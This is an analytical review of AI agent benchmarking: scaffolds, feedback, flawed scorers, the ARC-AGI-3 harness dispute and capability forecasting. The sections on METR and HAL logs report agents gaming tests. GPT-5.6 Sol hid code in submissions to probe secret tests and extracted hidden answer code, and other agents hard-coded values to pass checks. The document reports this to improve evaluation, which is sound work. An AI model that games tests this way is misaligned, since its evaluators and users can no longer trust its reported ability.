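Evaluation lowered the smallest model's score by 5 points and raised the other three models' scores by 5 to 7. In one run, Nano had to fly a drone 4 metres forward, along the y-axis, but gave the target as (4, 0, 0) instead of (0, 4, 0). In its later reasoning and evaluation steps, it accepted that target, "corrected" the drone's position to match it, and ended the task early. By contrast, o4-mini kept the coordinates right throughout.

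The evidence is thin. The drones were simulated, and scoring stopped at the first wrong action, so one early mistake could lower the score by several points. The decision about when to stop also moved from the reasoning step, where ReAct had it, to the evaluation step.

Still, the two studies are compatible, because Nano reviewed its own work while a separate model reviewed Qwen's. A weak model can benefit from a competent reviewer even if it can't review well itself. For o3, a stronger model, most of the gain came from the hard drone tasks, where it had plenty of room to improve. It earned 6 of the 13 points on those tasks with ReAct and 10 with evaluation.

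### Detailed feedback in AgencyBench

With oracle feedback, an agent usually learns only whether its answer is right. Agents get more detailed feedback in *AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 138 tasks across 32 scenarios, such as building a board game in several stages. If an agent's work meets less than 60% of a task's criteria, a language model playing the user lists the criteria the agent failed and explains why. To check this feedback, four human experts wrote their own explanations for a sample of 50 runs. Four other experts then rated how well these agreed with the model's, and the average rating was 4.69 out of 5.

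The published pass rates match whole numbers of scenarios out of 32. The last column below shows the number of scenarios gained in the second round divided by the number that had not passed in the first.

| Model | Passed in one round | Passed within two | Share of failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 17 | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 | 13 | 24% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 2 | 8 | 20% |
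| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 9 | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9 | 12 | 13% |
| GLM-4.6 | 9 | 12 | 13% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 8 | 10 | 8% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 1 | 3 | 6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3 | 3 | 0% |

With feedback, GPT-5.2 gained eight scenarios and Kimi gained six. Li and colleagues report relative increases, which make Kimi look like the best at using feedback because it started with only two scenarios. Its increase was 300%, compared with 89% for GPT-5.2.

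GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-4.6 were tied after one round, and GPT-5.2 was five scenarios ahead after two. A test with a single round would have missed any difference in how well they use feedback. But a lead of five out of 32 is within sampling error, so the three models may not really differ. GPT-5.2 repaired 8 of its 23 failures and DeepSeek repaired none of its 29, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

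### A small model without review and a strong model with it

On all these tasks, a weaker model without added self-correction scored well below a stronger model with it. How much of this difference comes from self-correction depends mainly on whether the agent gets outside information.

Most of the gap between a weaker model without review and a stronger model with it comes from the model. On GAIA, Qwen in plain ReAct scored 34.9% and Opus with DeReAct scored 62.6%, a gap of 27.7 points. Review raised Opus's score by only 1.0 point and Qwen's by 6.5. On SWE-bench Verified, the gap was 28.6 points, and review lowered Opus's score by 0.3 points and raised Qwen's by 7.0. In the drone study, o3 with evaluation earned 23 more points than Nano without it, and evaluation contributed at most 5 of them. Leaving out a review step therefore usually understates a strong model's ability only slightly,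 and using a badly chosen reviewer would understate it more.

Outside feedback can matter as much as the choice of model. In the first round of AgencyBench, Qwen3-235B passed one scenario and GPT-5.2 passed nine. GPT-5.2 passed another eight in the second round, after receiving feedback. On HLE, oracle feedback raised the agents' scores from about 24% to about 50%.

Such feedback is realistic for software with good tests, but rarely for questions like those in HLE. A programmer can return every failed test to the agent, so the score from a single attempt without those results understates what the programmer and agent can achieve together.

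## When scaffold, scorer or shortcuts raise a score above the model's ability

Weak scaffolds, small budgets and missing feedback push an agent's score below what the model can do. Other faults raise the score above the model's ability, so it is no longer a lower bound on that ability. ComtradeBench, a data extraction benchmark, had two such faults, one in its scaffold and one in its scorer. On its published leaderboard, the frontier models Kimi and Claude each scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. Zhang and colleagues traced this near tie to the two faults in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, which also compared four scaffolds on τ-bench.

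### How a script matched two frontier models

A ComtradeBench agent must fetch every page of records from a simulated trade-statistics service, retrying when the service fails. It must then remove duplicates and rows of totals, and submit the cleaned records with a short description and a log of the run. The published scaffold did nearly all of this in ordinary code, and the model only filled in slots such as which query to run. Two unrelated open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.3-70B, got the same series of scores on one task.

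A separate fault was that the scorer never compared the submitted records with the true ones. For correctness, worth 30 of the 100 points, it checked whether the number of records matched the number the agent had declared. For robustness, it gave points for a logged retry, not for the records that a retry should retrieve. Zhang and colleagues tested the scorer with prepared submissions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the correct records and a set of invented records with a consistent description both scored 0.987. An empty file with a tidy log scored 0.648.

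They then repaired both parts. The new scaffold leaves every decision to the model, which keeps the same tools. The new scorer compares the submission with the true records:

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of submitted records that are correct and R is the share of true records that the agent submitted. Duplicates and totals count as errors. An agent that submits two-thirds of the true records and nothing else has P = 1 and R = 0.67, for a score of 0.80.

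To separate the effects of the two repairs, Zhang and colleagues ran seven models on one task, with five sets of generated data, in all four combinations of old and new scaffold and scorer. In the old scaffold, every model scored 0.987 with the old scorer and 1.000 with the new one. The table shows the scores in the new scaffold.

| Model | New scorer | Old scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.000 | 0.902 |
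| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.948 |
| GPT-5 | 1.000 | 0.768 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.000 | 0.781 |
| GPT-4o | 0.400 | 0.614 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.000 | 0.523 |

Changing only the scorer left all seven models tied, because the old scaffold produced the same correct file with every model. Changing only the scaffold separated the models, but the old scorer still graded them inaccurately. Llama scored 0.523 for submissions with no correct records, while GPT-5 scored only 0.768 for perfect ones. The scores reflected the models' own work only after both changes.

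The old scaffold's 1.000 is still accurate for the whole system, because anyone who ran it on this task would get the right records. It says almost nothing about the model, since a script did nearly as well. Zhang and colleagues write the condition for a claim about the model as

D_claimed ⊆ D_model,

meaning that the decisions a benchmark claims to test must be among those the scaffold leaves to the model. An evaluator whose benchmark fails this condition can return the decisions to the model or present the score as a result for the system. Running a script without a model is a cheap way to find out whether there is a problem.

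### What the repaired benchmark measures

With both repairs in place, Zhang and colleagues ran eight models on five tasks, ten times each. Average scores now ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B.

The zeros may understate those two models. In an intermediate scaffold that handled paging and wrote the final file, Llama fetched about 83% of the records, as much as GPT-5 did. When it had to write out all the records itself, it submitted an empty file. Strong models can fail at this too. A sixth task required roughly 40,000 tokens of output (750 records at about 54 tokens each), but the models could write at most 12,000. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.043 on it, and Zhang and colleagues left the task out of the averages. Moving work from the scaffold to the model can therefore replace a score that is too high with one that is too low.

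The faulty scorer also produced a false finding in one of their experiments. They had registered a prediction that faults that worsen during a run harm agents more than steady faults of the same average severity. With that scorer, GPT-5's results matched the prediction, with a difference of 0.011, but the submitted data were equally correct in both conditions.

Some of the researchers who ran this audit had also built ComtradeBench. They had finalized its scaffold, scorer and leaderboard before they suspected a problem, so they did not design the benchmark to fail. But the four-way comparison covers one task, and the whole benchmark covers one narrow kind of data cleaning. When the researchers submitted corrupted results to the scorers of τ-bench and the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models write correct function calls, both scorers rejected them, so a scorer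 as weak as ComtradeBench's may be unusual. The researchers have not yet tried the scaffold repair on anyone else's benchmark.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

ComtradeBench's scorer gave credit for the wrong things without agents having to trick it, but a capable agent can also look for such weaknesses. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its own ReAct scaffold and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with that scaffold. METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using methods the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

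The model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, depends mostly on what METR does with those runs:

| Cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap equivalent to more than two and a half years of progress at the 207-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues measured.

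A small invented case shows how the rules diverge. Suppose an agent tries a task ten times, with three honest successes, five cheating runs and two honest failures. If s is the share of honest successes and c the share of cheating runs, the three rules give

s = 30%, s / (1 − c) = 60% and s + c = 80%.

Without cheating, the agent's success rate would have been s + qc, where s is the share of all runs it solved honestly, c is the share in which it cheated, and q is the share of the cheating runs it would have solved honestly. Nobody knows q. METR usually counts cheating runs as failures, which sets q to zero. This gives a lower bound on honest performance, sampling error aside, as long as METR caught all the cheating. Leaving the cheating runs out assumes that q equals the success rate in the other runs, which is too high if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck. Counting them as successes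 sets q to one.

The middle estimate has such a wide interval because excluding the cheating runs removes all the data for several long tasks, which do the most to determine a long horizon. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement, and 270 hours is far outside the range its tasks can measure. It judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. The lowest figure, 11.3 hours, fits that judgment. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos.

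METR also thinks the scaffold's prompts and the task wording influence how often a model cheats. If so, changing the prompt could raise or lower the score even if the model's ability stayed the same. Fixing the bugs and rerunning the affected tasks would be a better test because it would show how many of those tasks the model can solve without cheating.

A run in which the agent cheats still shows some ability, since extracting hidden source code takes skill. It may interest a security evaluator as evidence that the agent can find weaknesses in software, but it doesn't show whether the agent can complete the task that METR timed people on.

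### Shortcuts in HAL's logs

METR had to look for the cheating to find it, because a success rate alone would not have revealed it. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search 1,634 of HAL's run logs, from AssistantBench, SciCode and CORE-Bench, for shortcuts and other behaviour that scores don't show.

On AssistantBench, which requires searching the web, some agents raised their accuracy by guessing from common patterns. In eight cases an agent came across the benchmark's answer online, in a copy of the dataset or in a research paper. On SciCode and CORE-Bench, several agents wrote plausible values directly into their code to pass the tests. One CORE-Bench agent could not run a simulation comparing the energy use of two scheduling methods, so it answered with the method that usually consumes more.

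Kapoor and colleagues don't estimate how many points these shortcuts added. Finding an answer online doesn't always inflate the score, since in at least two of the eight cases the agent did not use it. People who checked samples of the flagged runs agreed with the language model 87% to 100% of the time, but those samples concerned other behaviours, such as ignoring instructions. The checks also could not show how many cases the search missed.

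The search uncovered a larger problem in a scaffold, the official few-shot agent for τ-bench's airline tasks. Its prompt includes worked examples, and some of them came from the test itself, so scores with this agent did not measure performance on unseen tasks, even though the models did nothing wrong. Kapoor and colleagues discarded all their runs with it, which had cost about $1,000. They report the leak only for the airline tasks, so it may not affect the few-shot scores on retail tasks in Zhang and colleagues' comparison.

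Benchmark errors can also lower scores, as grading mistakes on CORE-Bench did for Claude Opus 4.5. Evaluators therefore have to read logs of both successes and failures before calling a score a lower bound.

### Two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3

The dispute over GPT-6 Astra's scores on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, which come without instructions, is about help from the harness. For each completed level, the score is roughly

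(h / a)²,

where h is the number of actions a typical successful human player needed and a is the number the agent used. An agent that completes every level with twice as many actions as the human therefore scores 25%. Later levels count for more, and there is a limit on the extra credit for beating the human. A score of 62.7% is not the share of games won.

In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, tested Astra in two harnesses on unpublished games. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, with only the model's own notes as memory. The Provider Adapter harness uses the context management OpenAI built for its models, which preserves the models' private reasoning and compresses long conversations.

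| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |
| Extra-high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |

The best scores in the two harnesses, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. At the same level, the adapter added between 36 points (at maximum effort) and about 80 (at low effort). Runs with the adapter also cost less at every level, at $17,000 to $23,000 each compared with $26,000 to $50,000. The adapter's six scores lie within about 3 points of each other, so effort hardly mattered there. ARC Prize reports single runs rather than averages, so those small differences may be noise, but noise is much less likely to explain gaps of about 36 points or more between the harnesses at every level.

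### The case for counting 99.9%

OpenAI had made the main argument for the adapter two months earlier, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in ARC Prize's official harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to two features of that harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each turn, and it dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. On the 25 public games, keeping the reasoning and compressing the history raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

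OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and uses both settings in ChatGPT and Codex. By this argument, the official harness removed something the model normally has, so its scores were loose lower bounds on the model's ability. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figures, but ARC Prize ran the later tests of Astra and found an even larger gap in points.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts much of this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He allows general settings that a company did not develop for ARC-AGI-3 and that all its API customers can use. He thinks comparisons may be unequal when companies use different settings, but accepts this if they clearly report the settings and the cost.

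### The case against it

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the benchmark, explains that the official leaderboard excluded special harnesses because it is meant to measure the model's general intelligence, not the human intelligence that went into a system for playing these games. To show how much a harness can raise a score, the foundation released one that scores 100% on every public game by replaying recorded human moves. As with the ComtradeBench script, no model makes any decisions.

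The paper also describes a harness from researchers at Duke. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. The foundation concludes that success on games the designers have seen does not carry over to new ones. The example doesn't fit that conclusion well, because neither game is among the three that the paper lists as the designers' targets, so the harness helped on one new game and failed on another. These objections apply to harnesses that contain strategies for the games, and the Provider Adapter contains none.

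ARC Prize's other reasons for the Standard harness are stronger. A shared interface allows a fair comparison between companies, and ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games using only its own notes. It also says that Astra's result does not show that Astra is an AGI, partly because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real situations.

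TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. With both models in the Standard harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large gain. It would also be useful to compare both models using OpenAI's settings, but Sol's 38.3% with those settings comes from the public games. ARC Prize's paper describes those games as easier than the private ones, while its testing policy describes them as harder, so Sol's score can't safely be converted to a score on the private games.

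TNW also argues that OpenAI sells a model, while an assembled system earned the 99.9%. This objection is weak here because, as TNW notes, any developer can switch on the features the adapter uses. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers TNW quotes, criticise rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves. That practice could explain only a few points here, because the lowest of Astra's six adapter scores is 96.7%.

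Other harnesses reportedly produce similar gains. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in the official harness, and TNW reports that Nvidia built a harness in which the same model completed every level. Strands Agents, which makes a general-purpose agent toolkit, claims 99.95% for Opus 5 in its own harness. The vendor's claim needs an independent test on private games, because designers who know the public games can build a harness that produces very high scores on them.

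### Scores that training can inflate

Even with a minimal harness, a score can be inflated if the company trained the model for the benchmark's format. ARC Prize found a sign of this in Gemini 3, which used the correct colour code for an earlier ARC benchmark in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the code.

Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares Opus 5's results on ARC-AGI-3 and on Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning considers this consistent with training on similar puzzles. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replies that one unusual game could be an isolated setback,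 and that Opus 5 also lost to Opus 4.8 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite its large overall lead. The evidence suggests that the ARC-AGI-3 gain overstates the model's improvement on unfamiliar games in general, though it doesn't show what Anthropic trained on.

### Solved tasks, the model's decisions and real use

Much of the argument over inflated scores becomes clearer if we ask separately whether the agent really solved the task, whether the model made the important decisions, and whether the same setup would be available in practice.

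Astra did solve the games. A level ends only when the player reaches its winning state, and ARC Prize ran the tests and published replays. In that respect, Astra's 99.9% differs from GPT-5.6 Sol's 270 hours and the invented ComtradeBench records, where the scorer gave, or would have given, credit for work that nobody did.

The model also seems to have made the decisions. The adapter stores the model's reasoning and shortens its history but supplies no strategy, whereas the replay harness supplies every move. Even a harness with many tools can leave the decisions to the model. In another test, ARC Prize let Astra run code, and it wrote a maze solver and a model of moving guards. ARC Prize treats that result as the combined performance of model and tools because its human players had no such tools. That is a good reason not to compare the result with human performance, but Astra did write the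 tools itself.

Whether a setup would be available in real use depends on the user. Codex and ChatGPT keep reasoning and compress long histories, so 99.9% is a reasonable lower bound for Astra in products like these, on games of this kind. A developer whose software discards the reasoning between calls should expect something closer to the Standard result. With oracle feedback on Humanity's Last Exam, the model solves the questions and makes the decisions, but almost no user would have that feedback. A company could run the ComtradeBench scaffold's code every day, but it would learn from the 97.5 that it hardly needs a language model.

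## Predicting stronger agents from weaker ones

If the scorer and scaffold are sound, a small model's score is a lower bound on a stronger agent's score, as long as the stronger agent is at least as good on those tasks. An evaluator who can't afford to test the stronger agent would also want to know roughly how far above that bound it would score. Forecasters have tried to estimate this from the trend across earlier models, and some of their forecasts can now be checked.

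### From release date to Elo to agent score

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, set out to predict the score of the best agent at a given date. Few leading models have a score on any one agent benchmark, so a trend fitted directly to those scores would rest on very little data. They therefore worked in two steps. They fitted a straight line to the leading models' Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. They then fitted an S-curve from Elo to the benchmark score:

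E = a + b·t and S = σ(c + d·E),

where t is the release date, E the Elo rating, S the score, σ the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI, and a, b, c and d are fitted numbers. The line can use models that nobody has run as agents. The weakness is that Elo measures which answers people prefer in conversation. If a new kind of training makes models better agents without making them much better at chat, the forecasts will be too low.

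Pimpale and colleagues compared six methods of this kind. Some predicted the score directly from release date or training compute, and others replaced Elo with a measure extracted from many benchmarks. They back-tested the methods by fitting them to earlier models and checking their predictions for later ones. The back-tests covered 38 models on six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Because none of these benchmarks involves agents, and the choice of the Elo method depended partly on what data were available, the back-tests are only indirect evidence that the method works for agents.

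The low-elicitation forecast uses 17 models in the researchers' own simple scaffold, with no extra inference compute, and the high-elicitation forecast uses the best publicly reported scores. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public result. The 33% was a valid lower bound but 29 points too low, although the public result may have used far more compute per task as well as a better scaffold.

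### The forecasts for January 2026

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the best scores at the end of 2025, which the table shows beside the forecasts. Cybench consists of professional cybersecurity competition tasks. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine learning problems, and a score of 1.0 on it is expert level.

| Benchmark | Low-elicitation forecast | High-elicitation forecast | Best score |
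|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | 1.13 |

The high-elicitation forecast was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. On RE-Bench, Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to reach a score of 1.0 around December 2026. Agents reached it about a year earlier, which was still within the forecast's 95% interval of August 2025 to May 2033. Some of the RE-Bench error may come from comparing a low-elicitation forecast with the best score anyone achieved.

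People did about as well as the curves on two of the benchmarks and much better on the third. The median participant in Epoch AI's survey predicted 88% on SWE-bench Verified, 62% on Cybench and 1.1 on RE-Bench.

A fair test of the 54% forecast needs scores from a simple scaffold. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) reports scores for current models in mini-swe-agent, a bare command-line scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest at 76.8%, 23 points above the forecast. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's cheapest tier, scored 70.0%. On the log-odds scale that the S-curve uses, the rise from 33% to 76.8% is about 2.2 times the predicted rise from 33% to 54%. Part of the difference may come from the scaffolds, since the 33% came from a different one.

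By September 2026, the forecast was too low by a wider margin. Pimpale and colleagues expected low-elicitation agents to reach 90% in January 2028, but 16 months earlier, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) already listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% in mini-swe-agent.

The forecasts also implied that the elicitation gap on this benchmark would stay at about 33 points. But in early 2026, the best score anywhere was only about 4 points above the best in mini-swe-agent. Adding a fixed 29 points to every simple-scaffold score would have put Opus 4.5 above 100%. Pimpale and colleagues had anticipated a likely reason for the smaller gap. Nearly all their data came from models that didn't use extra compute to reason before answering, and they warned that reasoning models could make their estimates too conservative. Most of the top models in the February run used high reasoning effort, so they did some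 of what had required a scaffold in 2024.

### How far the benchmark's flaws change the verdict

SWE-bench Verified had faults that pushed scores both up and down. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. Experts found serious problems in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. For example, some tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned. If no correct solution could pass those 82, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, so the forecast of 87% would have been impossible to reach legitimately and the actual 80.9% would have been close to the maximum.

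But models had also been trained on some of the answers. Every frontier model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned of the parameter from later versions of the software. If Vals AI ran all 500 tasks, Opus 5's score of 97.0% means that it failed at most 15, so it passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones. Either many of those tasks are less broken than the audit suggests, or the model had learned what the hidden tests required.

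The high-elicitation forecast therefore came close to the published score, but that is little evidence of how well it predicted ability. The low-elicitation forecast missed by too much for leaked answers alone to explain. If they added about 6 points to Opus 4.5's score, as those 31 tasks did to GPT-5.2's, its score without them would still be 17 points above the forecast. The misses on Cybench and RE-Bench don't depend on these faults.

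A change in test setup can also look like progress in the models. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, model performance improved significantly when it upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026. Epoch AI re-evaluated key models and shows only the new results by default. If old and new scores were joined in one trend line, the gains from the upgrade would look like improvements in the models.

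### Predicting scores from part of a benchmark

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tests a more modest kind of prediction, which still requires running the new agent, but on fewer tasks. Ndzomga fits a regression to other agents' full scores and their results on a selection of tasks, then uses it to predict the new agent's full score from its results on the same tasks. The data cover eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations.

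Ndzomga judged the predictions by rank order and by the scores themselves. Spearman's ρ is 1 when the predicted and actual rankings agree perfectly. For scores, the measure is

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where yᵢ is agent i's actual score, ŷᵢ the predicted one and ȳ the average of the actual scores. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every agent the average.

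Predictions can rank agents perfectly and still have a negative R². Suppose five agents score 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60%, and every prediction is 15 points too high. The ranking is perfect, so ρ is 1. But the squared errors add up to 1,125 and the squared distances of the scores from their average add up to 1,000, so R² is about −0.13.

| Agents to predict | Rank order (ρ) | Scores (R²) |
|---|---|---|
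| One agent, from all the others | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Each new agent, from earlier ones | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| All agents in an unseen scaffold | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| A random fifth of the agents | 0.90 | 0.54 |

Predictions of rank order stayed accurate in every test, but predictions of scores got much worse when the scaffold was new. These figures are somewhat inflated because they use the task-selection method that worked best on each benchmark. Averaged over all methods, R² for a new scaffold was 0.50.

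One reason may be that a new scaffold changes which tasks an agent solves. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that this task-by-task variation is larger between scaffolds than between models. But the scaffold can't be the whole explanation, because R² was lowest when a random fifth of the agents was held out, and most scaffolds would then appear in both the training and test data. Seven of the benchmarks have only 13 to 38 agents each, so a fifth is between three and eight agents, and R² is very unstable in groups that small. Those seven also have just two scaffolds each, so holding one out can remove half the data used to fit the regression.

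The stable rank order also shows only that part of a benchmark ranks agents much as the whole does when each agent keeps its own scaffold. Models could still rank differently on another scaffold. On Online Mind2Web, for instance, Ndzomga's recommended selection of tasks gave a ρ of 0.91 for an unseen scaffold, even though Hardy and colleagues found that model rankings on that benchmark hardly carry over between scaffolds.

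The recommended rule keeps only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. The information a task provides about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is its pass rate. This value is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50% but about 0.02 at 2%. The rule cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and still ranked agents well. Selecting the hardest tasks gave the worst results by far, with an average ρ of 0.64 and an R² of −3.36, because nearly every agent failed them.

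For an evaluator with a limited budget, running the strong agent on half the tasks is much safer than guessing its score from a weak agent's score. Testing on half the tasks works less well after a big jump in capability, when tasks that used to be moderately difficult have become easy. Ndzomga advises running all the tasks in that case.

### Why weak models say little about long tasks

Long tasks are the hardest to forecast, because small differences in reliability add up over many steps. If an agent completes each step with probability p, every step must succeed, and the steps are independent, it completes a task of t steps with probability

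P = pᵗ.

With 20 steps, 90% reliability per step gives a 12% success rate on the whole task, and 97% gives 54%. The two agents differ by 7 points on a single step, a gap that could easily go undetected in a test of 50 tasks. With 50 steps, the success rates are 0.5% and 22%. An evaluator who tried the weaker agent on 50 such tasks would most likely see no successes and have no evidence that the stronger agent can do a fifth of them.

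Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to get the longest task an agent completes with probability s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

For s = 50%, H is about 7 steps at 90% reliability, 23 at 97% and 69 at 99%. Each additional percentage point of reliability adds more steps than the last.

They then tested real models on a deliberately simple task. The model gets a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. On every turn it receives one word and must add that word's number to a running total. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning. All the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models except the smallest, with 4 billion parameters, were almost perfect on the first turn, but larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, a difference that a one-turn test would not have shown.

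### When the steps are not independent

The formula assumes that reliability is the same at every step and that no mistake can be repaired. Sinha and colleagues found that reliability falls as a run goes on. A model with a constant 99% reliability per turn would have a 50% chance of keeping the total correct for 69 turns. Qwen3-32B, the best of these models, fell below 50% within 15 turns. To find out why, they edited the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals were wrong. The larger this share was, the more errors the model made at turn 100. Larger models performed better with a long, correct history, but errors in the history affected them no less.

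Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not have this problem. Reasoning also increased how many additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, by far more than any trend fitted to models that answer directly would have predicted. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, managed at most six. Its reasoning counterpart R1 managed over 100, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and GPT-5 2,176.

Recovery from mistakes works the other way. The shop agent recovered from its first failed tool call, but the formula would count that run as a failure. If an agent repairs a share r of its errors, its effective reliability per step is

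p + (1 − p)r.

If an agent gets 90% of steps right (p) and recovers from 50% of its errors (r), its effective success rate per step is 95%, and its success rate over 20 steps rises from 12% to 36%. Recovery takes extra steps, so it also depends on the agent's budget. Sinha and colleagues count a run as over at the first wrong total, which suits their task but not software work, where an agent can rerun the tests and try again.

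Tasks also differ in difficulty, so the steps' outcomes are not independent even if the agent never repairs anything. Suppose that every step is certain to succeed on half the tasks, and each step succeeds 80% of the time on the other half. The average reliability is still 90%, but the agent completes about 51% of the 20-step tasks, because it finishes all of the easy half and almost none of the hard half. The formula shows how quickly small differences grow, but it is a poor way to calculate a real agent's score from its average reliability per step.

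### Zero successes in 50 tasks

A score of zero looks like a definite result, but it leaves a good deal of room. If the true success rate is q and the tasks are independent, the probability of failing all n tasks is (1 − q)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce this at least 5% of the time is

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is 5.8% for 50 tasks. A common shortcut is 3/n, or 6%. (The Wilson interval gives 7.1% because it is two-sided.) An evaluator who wants to push the limit below 1% needs about 300 tasks without a single success.

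This limit applies only to the setup the evaluator tested. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a 50-task subset, o3 at medium effort scored 0% in a run that cost $586. In OpenAI's audit, o3 did not consistently solve 138 of the full 500 tasks. If those were all the tasks it struggled with, it reliably solved the other 72% in a different setup. The 0% score almost certainly reflects the setup. On the same leaderboard, DeepSeek R1 scored 0% in a run that cost $4 and 6% in another that cost $147.

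A score of zero is even less useful for predicting the next tier, because it provides no trend to extrapolate. A weak model with a true success rate of 5% and one with a true rate of 0.001% would both usually score zero, but a forecaster who knew those rates would expect very different results from their successors. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.5's score of 0.43% in May 2026 gave no indication that GPT-6 Astra would reach 62.7% in the same harness by September.

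### When extrapolation is reasonable

Estimating the score of an untested tier requires scores from at least two tested ones, and preferably more, because a line fits any two points perfectly. The scores should also be well away from zero and 100%. For example, suppose a small, a medium and a large model are equally spaced on a capability scale, and the log-odds of success rise linearly with capability. An evaluator tests the small and medium models on 50 tasks each and predicts the large model's score. The last column shows how far the prediction moves as the small model's score varies across its 95% interval, with the medium model's score held fixed.

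| Small model | Medium model | Predicted for large model | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 75% | 35% to 95% |
| 15 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 70% | 56% to 81% |

The predictions are similar, but the one based on a single success is almost useless. Faulty tasks and leaked answers distort the last few points before a perfect score, as they did on SWE-bench Verified.

All the models should run in the same scaffold, with the same budget and scorer. Otherwise the slope reflects changes in the tests as well as the models' progress. Starace found that scaffold gaps do not shrink steadily from tier to tier, so a scaffold correction measured on one tier can't be assumed to hold for the next. The resulting estimate applies only to the stronger model in that scaffold.

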